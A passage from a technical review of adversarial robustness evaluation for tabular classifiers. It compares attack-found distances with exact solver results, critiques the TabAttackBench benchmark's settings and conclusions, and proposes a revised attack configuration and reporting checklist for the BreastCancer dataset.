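where rᵢ is how far feature i can move in the harmful direction before it reaches its limit. With weights of 3, 1 and 1 and a margin of 0.9, the distance without limits is 0.18. If the first feature can move by only 0.1, it contributes 0.3, the other two have to supply the remaining 0.6, and the distance rises to 0.30.

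Running the whole attack pipeline on a logistic regression model first is a useful check. If the measured distances don't match the formula for distance to the decision boundary, something is wrong with the scaling, clipping or search settings, and the results for more complex models can't be trusted.

A solver can also find the exact distance to the nearest error for small neural networks. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), so each unit is either off or linear. A mixed-integer program gives each unit a binary variable for its state, and the network is linear once all these variables are fixed. The solver searches the combinations of states and discards groups that it can prove contain no error closer than the closest found so far.

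*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) shows that this works for any allowed region made of flat-sided pieces. Such a region can be an L-infinity ball with range limits, linear rules between features and a choice of categories, so it suits tabular data well. An L2 ball is curved, so it needs a solver that also handles quadratic constraints.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, used such a solver to compare the L-infinity distances that attacks find with the exact distances. They tested 18 small image networks, each with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, on more than 2,200 images per dataset. The table shows how much longer the attacks' distances were on average.

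| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Best of seven attacks for each image | 4.1% | 2.2% |

DeepFool was the worst of the iterative attacks in the table on MNIST and the best on CIFAR-10, which is a good reason to use several attacks. The pooled result was also slightly unfair between models, because in all six architectures the excess was one to four percentage points larger for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one. In the worst case it was 8.8% against 4.5%. Errors of this size hardly matter when one model's distances are twice another's, but they could easily reverse the order of two models 3% apart.

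Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack with exact minimum distances from a solver, using a small MNIST network before and after adversarial training. On the 35 cases that the solver finished for both versions, the average L-infinity distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18 after training, a factor of about 4.3. The exact average rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack overestimated both averages by a similar proportion, so its estimate of the increase was nearly correct, although in many individual cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's.

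In those cases, random starting points hardly helped, but a small first step toward the exact answer did. This suggests starting some runs with a small step toward adversarial examples that other attacks have found.

Both studies leave out images on which the solver timed out, and these may well be harder for attacks too. Averages can also hide an attack's failures. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) found perturbations only 1.3% to 9.0% shorter on average than Carlini-Wagner's on 16 of 18 networks. On a network with ten hidden layers, the averages were almost equal, but they excluded the 12.2% of images on which Carlini-Wagner found no adversarial perturbation.

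For larger networks, verification tools usually give only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while attacks give an upper bound. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's upper bounds on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training. If model A's distance on some row lies between 0.02 and 0.06 and model B's lies between 0.03 and 0.05, we can't tell from the bounds which model is more robust on that row.

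Many tabular networks may be small enough to verify exactly. The previous section's network, with 30 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, has 128 ReLUs and about 6,000 weights, well within the range of sizes that Marro and Lombardi tested. For decision trees, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes exact verification as generally possible but computationally demanding, and notes that checking one fixed ε is potentially much easier than finding the minimum distance.

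Using an exact solver for trees and an attack for a neural network favors the network, because only its score can be too high. If the trees still score higher, they are more robust on those test rows. If the network scores higher, its lead may be partly or entirely due to adversarial examples the attack missed.

### Tabular foundation models

The table shows accuracy before and after CAA for six of the nine models that Djilani and colleagues tested. They measured accuracy only on rows from the positive class, such as phishing links, so these figures are recall.

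| Model | Loans | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% → 5.6% | 93.6% → 8.3% | 75.5% → 46.0% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

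They conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised models. This is true of these scores, but it depends heavily on STG, a model on which CAA behaved erratically in the tests described in the AutoAttack section. The evidence that foundation models are more vulnerable than boosted trees is weaker, since TabPFNv2 and TabICL did better than XGBoost on phishing links, worse on intensive care data and about the same on loans.

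The labelled rows that a foundation model receives, called its context, are effectively part of the model. If an evaluator draws a new context sample after building the adversarial examples, those examples are tested on a different model from the one they were built against. On the loan data, TabPFNv2's accuracy was 9.2% on examples built with its exact context and 46.0% on examples built with a tenth of that context. Evaluators should therefore keep the context rows, their order and any random preprocessing fixed during the attack, and publish them with the model.

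### Models with different clean accuracy

In the intensive-care data, the random forest recognised only 49.3% of positive cases before any attack, while XGBoost recognised 80.4%. The forest's robust accuracy of 11.0% is partly due to those earlier mistakes. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that survive the attack, which is 22% for the forest and 44% for XGBoost. On the loan data, the two measures rank XGBoost and TabICL differently. XGBoost has slightly higher robust accuracy (10.3% against 10.2%), but a smaller share of its correct predictions survives (15% against 17%).

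Robust accuracy matters more to someone deploying the model, because a wrong answer is harmful whether or not an attacker caused it. The surviving share, meaning the fraction of correct predictions that stay correct under attack, is more useful for studying robustness itself, but a model can raise it by getting only the easiest rows right, so it needs to appear next to clean accuracy.

If the attack targets only one class, the decision threshold matters too. Lowering the score needed for a positive label by 0.5 gives every positive row an extra 0.5 of margin. This raises recall with and without an attack, but it also increases the number of false alarms. Adversarial training raised TabNet's clean recall on the intensive-care data from 79.7% to 98.4% and its recall under CAA from 5.5% to 58.5%. Some of that gain may come from labelling more patients as positive. On the loan data, the same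 training left TabNet with a recall of 0% even without an attack.

The comparison is fairer if evaluators set each model's threshold on validation rows before attacking, so that all the models have the same false-positive rate, for example 10%. The models may still differ in recall, but none can gain robustness by raising more false alarms.

It also helps to subtract the gap between the models' scores on clean data from the gap under attack. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets under eight kinds of data corruption. TabPFN had the higher average score under all eight, by 0.014 to 0.046, but it was already ahead by 0.026 on clean data. Its lead was smaller than that under five of the corruptions, which means XGBoost's score fell less under those five.

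## A tabular benchmark examined setting by setting

*TabAttackBench*, whose journal version appeared in November 2025, is a good test case for the advice so far because it reports enough results for readers to check its conclusions. It runs five standard attacks on tabular data against four models: logistic regression, a small network with two hidden layers, TabTransformer, and FT-Transformer, which turns every feature into a vector before applying attention. The eleven datasets have 5 to 105 columns after one-hot encoding, and the numerical features range from 0 to 1.

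| Attack | Norm | Published settings |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | One step of ε |
| BIM and PGD | L-infinity | 10 steps of ε/10 |
| DeepFool | L2 | Up to 50 steps, overshoot 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 10 rounds of 10 steps, learning rate 0.1, c starts at 0.001, κ = 0 |
| Gaussian noise | L-infinity | Random noise clipped to ε |

*TabAttackBench* uses the same ε values for both norms: 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, plus 0 for clean accuracy. Only the preprint gives the number of Carlini-Wagner steps per round and the learning rate, so nobody could reproduce that attack from the journal version alone.

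The team concludes that L-infinity attacks succeed more often and that L2 attacks make less noticeable changes. The benchmark has real strengths. It sweeps ε, it includes a noise baseline, and its appendix lists results for every attack on all 44 combinations of dataset and model. The noise baseline is informative on jm1, a dataset about software defects. Noise with an average L2 length of 0.71 broke none of the rows that logistic regression had classified correctly, while FGSM, with an average length of 0.69, raised the success rate to 95.7%. (Success rates in this section count rows that the model already had wrong.)

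### One epsilon axis for two norms

The benchmark plots attack success against ε with both norms on the same axis. At equal ε, a perfect L-infinity attack always does at least as well as a perfect L2 attack (see the first section), so the team's finding that L2 attacks need larger budgets on the wine-quality data is expected from the geometry.

For its later analyses, the team used the ε that most often worked best for each attack, which was 0.3 for the L-infinity attacks and 1 for the L2 attacks. The relative size of these budgets depends on the number of columns. An L-infinity ε of 0.3 allows an L2 length of up to 0.3 × √105 = 3.07 on Adult, which has 105 columns, but only 0.67 on phoneme, a speech dataset with five. On phoneme and both wine datasets, the L2 budget of 1 allows every perturbation that the L-infinity budget allows.

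At these budgets, the results in the appendix don't support the conclusion about effectiveness. If we compare the more successful L2 attack with the most successful L-infinity attack for each combination of dataset and model, L2 wins 17 times, L-infinity wins 13 times, and 14 are ties. This shows that the winner depends on the choice of budgets, but not that L2 attacks are stronger, because 0.3 and 1 aren't a fair match either.

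Some of these results also show that attacks missed errors within their budget. On the red-wine data, PGD succeeded on 81.3% of rows against TabTransformer, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner each succeeded on 79.7%. The L2 budget there allows every perturbation available to PGD, so each L2 attack missed at least five of the 320 rows.

### Distances measured at different epsilons

Two of the reported distances look too large for the attack's allowed region. The journal text gives PGD's average L2 distance against logistic regression as 4.42 on Adult and 1.27 on phoneme. At ε = 0.3, which it describes as the standard setting for this analysis, the limits are 3.07 and 0.67.

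The appendix suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the distance figures use a different ε for each model. For phoneme, PGD's best ε against logistic regression was 1, which allows an L2 length of up to 2.24. For Adult, the preprint attributes the 4.42 to the small neural network, whose best ε was also 1, with a limit of 10.2. At ε = 0.3, the appendix gives 0.60 for logistic regression on phoneme and 1.33 for the neural network on Adult, both within the limits for that ε. The projection seems to have worked, and the errors are in the description of ε and the name of the model.

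Using different values of ε also affects the comparison between attacks. Against FT-Transformer on BreastCancer, the team reports perturbations of length 2.11 for PGD at ε = 1 and 0.34 for BIM at ε = 0.1, a more than sixfold difference. With both attacks at ε = 0.3, the lengths are 0.89 and 0.57.

The finding that L2 attacks are less perceptible has a further problem, because it compares minimum-norm attacks with fixed-budget ones, which may use the full ε even if a tenth of it would have been enough. On Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, FGSM's average L2 length against logistic regression was 1.29 at ε = 0.3. When the team used each model's own best ε, none of the L-infinity attacks averaged more than 0.25. (The appendix lists that ε as 0.07, which isn't on the published grid. The lengths would fit 0.05 better.)

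DeepFool's average L2 length against logistic regression on Higgs was only 0.014, so the L2 attack would still produce shorter perturbations by that measure, which is the one it tries to minimise. Measuring length in L-infinity would give the L-infinity attacks the same advantage. A fairer test would first shorten every successful perturbation by line search, then compare the two families on measures that neither minimises, such as deviation, using only the rows where both succeeded.

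The team also found a correlation of −0.54 between DeepFool's success rate and the L2 length of its perturbations, and took this as a sign of efficiency. A simpler explanation is that some models are easier to break. A minimum-norm attack will succeed more often on those models, and with shorter perturbations, regardless of how good its search is.

### Categories that the gradient never reached

On the three datasets with categorical features, FGSM and BIM attacks on the neural networks changed almost none of the one-hot columns, while PGD changed about half. The team suggests that PGD's projection makes it better at handling these features, but the results fit a more mundane explanation.

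FGSM changes every column with a nonzero gradient unless a range limit blocks the change. If it leaves almost all of Adult's 99 one-hot columns unchanged, their gradients are almost certainly zero, perhaps because the networks convert the columns to category numbers first. PGD would then leave those columns at the values set by its random start. Clipping undoes the half of the random changes that push a column below 0 or above 1, and the remaining half gives the observed 50%.

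At ε = 0.3, a surviving random change has a mean square of 0.3²/3 = 0.03. With half of the changes surviving, the 99 columns contribute 99 × 0.015, or about 1.49, to the squared length. BIM's average length of 0.63 on the small network suggests that the six numerical features add 0.63², or about 0.40. The total is about 1.9, which gives a length of about 1.37, close to the 1.33 in the appendix. These changes don't alter any category either, because ε is below 0.5.

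Logistic regression does respond to fractional categories. FGSM's perturbations on Adult had an average length of 1.96 against logistic regression and 0.63 against the small network, so roughly 90% of the squared length against logistic regression came from one-hot columns. FGSM succeeded 99.97% of the time against logistic regression and 29.9% of the time against the network, but this gap is weak evidence of which model is more robust to changes a person could make.

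### Logistic regression as an answer key

For logistic regression, the evaluator can calculate the exact distance to the decision boundary and so won't mistake a failed attack for robustness. The table gives success rates at the team's standard budgets.

| Dataset | Error before any attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 29.1% | 29.1% | 99.9% | 66.1% |
| jm1 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 34.4% | 95.7% |
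| Adult | 16.6% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| MiniBooNE | 22.8% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On phoneme and jm1, Carlini-Wagner's success rate equals the model's original error rate, and its average L2 distance is zero to four decimal places. The attack therefore apparently changed the prediction for none of the correctly classified rows, although DeepFool found adversarial examples within the budget for nearly all the phoneme rows. Carlini-Wagner's 10 rounds of 10 steps allowed 100 gradient evaluations, compared with up to 90,000 under Foolbox's defaults. The short rounds are the most likely cause of the failure, but early stopping or the search over c may also have contributed, and only a rerun could distinguish their effects.

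The appendix also reports that Carlini-Wagner changed 99.9% of the features on jm1 in a run where the average distance was zero. These changes are probably rounding errors from converting each value to the attack's search variable and back. A count of changed features needs a tolerance, such as 0.0001 of each feature's range.

PGD has a smaller failure of the same kind. FGSM is the best possible L-infinity attack on a linear model, yet on the phoneme dataset PGD succeeded on only 54.5% of rows against FGSM's 66.1%, so PGD missed at least 125 breakable rows out of 1,081. As the section on PGD showed, steps that add up to ε are too short when the attack starts from a random point. The team also averaged its results over five runs. Counting a row as broken if any of the five runs broke it would have required no extra runs and could only have raised the success rate.

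The team may not have used the published step size. On phoneme, PGD's average perturbation was 92% as long as FGSM's. On a linear model with room to move in both directions, ten steps of ε/10 would give about 81%, while Foolbox's default of 40 steps of ε/30 would give about 91%. When discussing BIM, the team also mentions a "default" α of 0.2 with 10 steps, which matches Foolbox's defaults, where 0.2 means 0.2ε. Range limits could affect the length comparison, so it doesn't prove an error, but it is a reason to check the configuration files.

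### Success that falls as epsilon rises

Against FT-Transformer on BreastCancer, BIM's success rate fell from about 35% to nearly zero as ε rose to 1. All 30 features are numerical and run from 0 to 1, so at ε = 1 the attacker can turn any row into any other. The model classifies 97% of test rows correctly, so it must predict both labels, and a perfect attack would therefore succeed on every row. BIM did worse than random noise with the same ε, which had an 18% success rate. On MiniBooNE, BIM's success rate fell from 100% to about 40%, although a perfect attack would again reach 100%.

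The team noticed the problem and traced it to the search. Reducing α from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the steps to 20 removed the drop, but because both settings changed at once, it is unclear which of them mattered. The appendix seems to keep the old settings, since BIM succeeds on only 22.8% of these rows at ε = 0.3, while FGSM succeeds on 35.1%.

The experiment supports only the claim that FT-Transformer is harder for BIM to search with those settings, not that it has "unique adversarial robustness characteristics", as the team also infers. The team's more general view that transformers are more robust, particularly on Adult, conflicts with its own appendix. At the standard budgets, the most successful attack on Adult succeeded on 97.5% of rows for FT-Transformer and 41.4% for the small network.

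### What needs a rerun

Much of this could be settled without running another attack. The *TabAttackBench* code repository has a folder for the adversarial examples. Anyone with those files could measure each example in both norms, combine the attacks row by row, and check whether any category actually changed.

A rerun is needed to find out how well Carlini-Wagner does with enough steps, which norm is more damaging at matched budgets, and whether FT-Transformer resists a better search. The evidence that the models are fragile doesn't depend on the rerun, because DeepFool broke logistic regression on every Higgs row with very short perturbations, and a stronger attack could only find shorter ones.

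### A revised configuration for 30 features

BreastCancer is a convenient dataset for a worked example. It has two classes and 569 rows, and its 30 features are ten measurements of cell nuclei, each given as a mean, a standard error and a "worst" value. The threat-model settings come first:

- **Units:** each change is a fraction of that feature's range over all 569 rows. Every model then faces the same raw budgets, and each keeps its own scaler as its first layer.
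- **Limits:** values stay between 0 and 1, and all 30 features can change, because measurement error could affect any of them.
- **Goal:** any wrong label counts, but the report separates the classes, because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.
- **Rows:** five splits of 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test, arranged so that each row is a test row once. This reduces the standard error at 50% accuracy from 4.7 points with one test set of 114 rows to about 2.1. The results then describe five trained copies of each model.

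The provisional grids are:

- L-infinity: 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64, 1
- L2: 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64, 1.28, 2.56, 5.48

In the benchmark, DeepFool's average L2 distances on this dataset ranged from 0.25 to 0.74, near the middle of the L2 grid. Dividing by 4.4, the typical ratio for 30 features, gives L-infinity distances of roughly 0.06 to 0.17. The last value in each grid (√30 ≈ 5.48 for L2) lets the attacker reach any row, so the correct result at that value is known. A pilot on the validation rows can be used to adjust the other values before anyone looks at the test results.

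The next table gives the search settings and the maximum combined number of forward and backward passes per row over the nine nonzero values of ε.

| Attack | Settings | L-infinity passes | L2 passes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line search | Toward the 20 nearest rows with the other predicted label, 10 halvings each | 200 | 200 | Needs no gradient and always finds an error |
| FGSM | One gradient, tried at every ε | 11 | 11 | Exact on linear models, apart from range limits in L2 |
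| BIM | 100 steps from the clean row; α = ε/10 (L-infinity) or ε/4 (L2) | 1,800 | 1,800 | Steps can cross the ball several times |
| PGD | As BIM, from 5 random starts | 9,000 | 9,000 | Covers rows where the clean start gets stuck |
| APGD | Margin loss, 100 steps, 10 random starts | 18,000 | 18,000 | Sets its own step size; DLR fails with two classes |
| FAB | Two classes, 100 steps, 9 starts | 1,800 | 1,800 | Searches near the boundary |
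| FMN | 1,000 steps, initial step tuned on validation rows | 2,000 | 2,000 | Gives a distance in both norms |
| Random subsets | 5,000 tries at each ε, in place of Square Attack | 45,000 | n/a | Finds errors that gradients miss |
| DeepFool | 50 steps, overshoot 0.02, then 10 halvings | n/a | 110 | Quick estimate, with the overshoot removed |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9 rounds of 1,000 steps, learning rate 0.01, c starts at 0.001, κ = 0, no early stopping | n/a | 18,000 | Enough steps to reach the boundary |
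| Total | | 77,811 | 50,921 | |

APGD, FAB and the random subsets replace AutoAttack. Every attack should use the logits (0, z) and return the best example it found. A row counts as broken at ε if any attack, including those run in the other norm, produces an example with a norm of at most ε.

The step sizes and learning rate are starting points. For each model, the evaluator should test BIM step sizes (α) of ε/2, ε/4, ε/10 and ε/25 and Carlini-Wagner learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on the 57 validation rows of each split, then use the best values in the final run. If an attack succeeds on more validation rows when the number of steps is doubled, the step counts in the table are too low.

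The checks come before any ranking of models:

1. Run everything on logistic regression and compare the distances with the exact ones. In L2 with range limits, the best attack changes each feature by λ times its weight, in the harmful direction, until the feature reaches its limit. Bisection finds the λ at which the margin reaches zero. The best distance for each row should be within 1% of the exact one.
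2. Look at BIM, PGD and APGD separately at the largest ε. Each should break nearly every row. The combined result can't reveal a failure here, because the line search guarantees 100%.
3. Plot each attack's raw curve and investigate any rise in robust accuracy.
4. Add 100 random perturbations per row at every ε, in the same norm as the attack. The original benchmark compared noise at ε = 1 with L-infinity attacks at 0.3.
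5. Recalculate the label, norm and range of every returned row outside the attack library.
6. Count the adversarial rows in which a "worst" value is below the corresponding mean. No real sample could produce such a row, so a high count would call for a constrained attack.

The total is 128,732 passes per row, or about 73 million for all 569 rows. Tuning BIM and Carlini-Wagner as described adds about 19.5 million. One run through the original benchmark's grid takes about 600 passes per row, so the revised version needs more than 200 times as many. This is still fast for a small network, because the evaluator can run all the rows, starts and values of ε in large batches. For a transformer, it makes sense to run the random subsets last and only on rows that no other attack has broken.

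The evaluator can retest the claim about which norm is more effective by using logistic regression as the reference model. Its median exact distances in L-infinity and L2 give a matched pair of budgets for comparing attacks on the other three models.

The report for each model would then contain:

| Result | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | One figure per class | Shows whether the model favours one label |
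| Robust accuracy | Every ε in both norms, all attacks combined, with 95% intervals | Lets readers see where models' curves cross |
| Average robust accuracy | ε from 0 to 0.32 in L-infinity and 0 to 1.28 in L2 | Summarises the curve without letting distant rows dominate |
| Rows that only one attack broke | Count per attack | Shows how much the result depends on a single search |
| Gain from the last doubling of steps | Validation rows per attack | Shows whether the search had settled |
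| Error on logistic regression | Largest percentage above the exact distance, per norm | Tests the whole pipeline against a known answer |
| Rows that noise broke | Every ε in both norms | Shows where the budget itself is too large |
| Impossible rows | Share with a "worst" value below the mean | Shows how far the norm ball departs from real data |
| Computation | Average and maximum passes per row, with tuning listed separately | Lets others plan a repeat |
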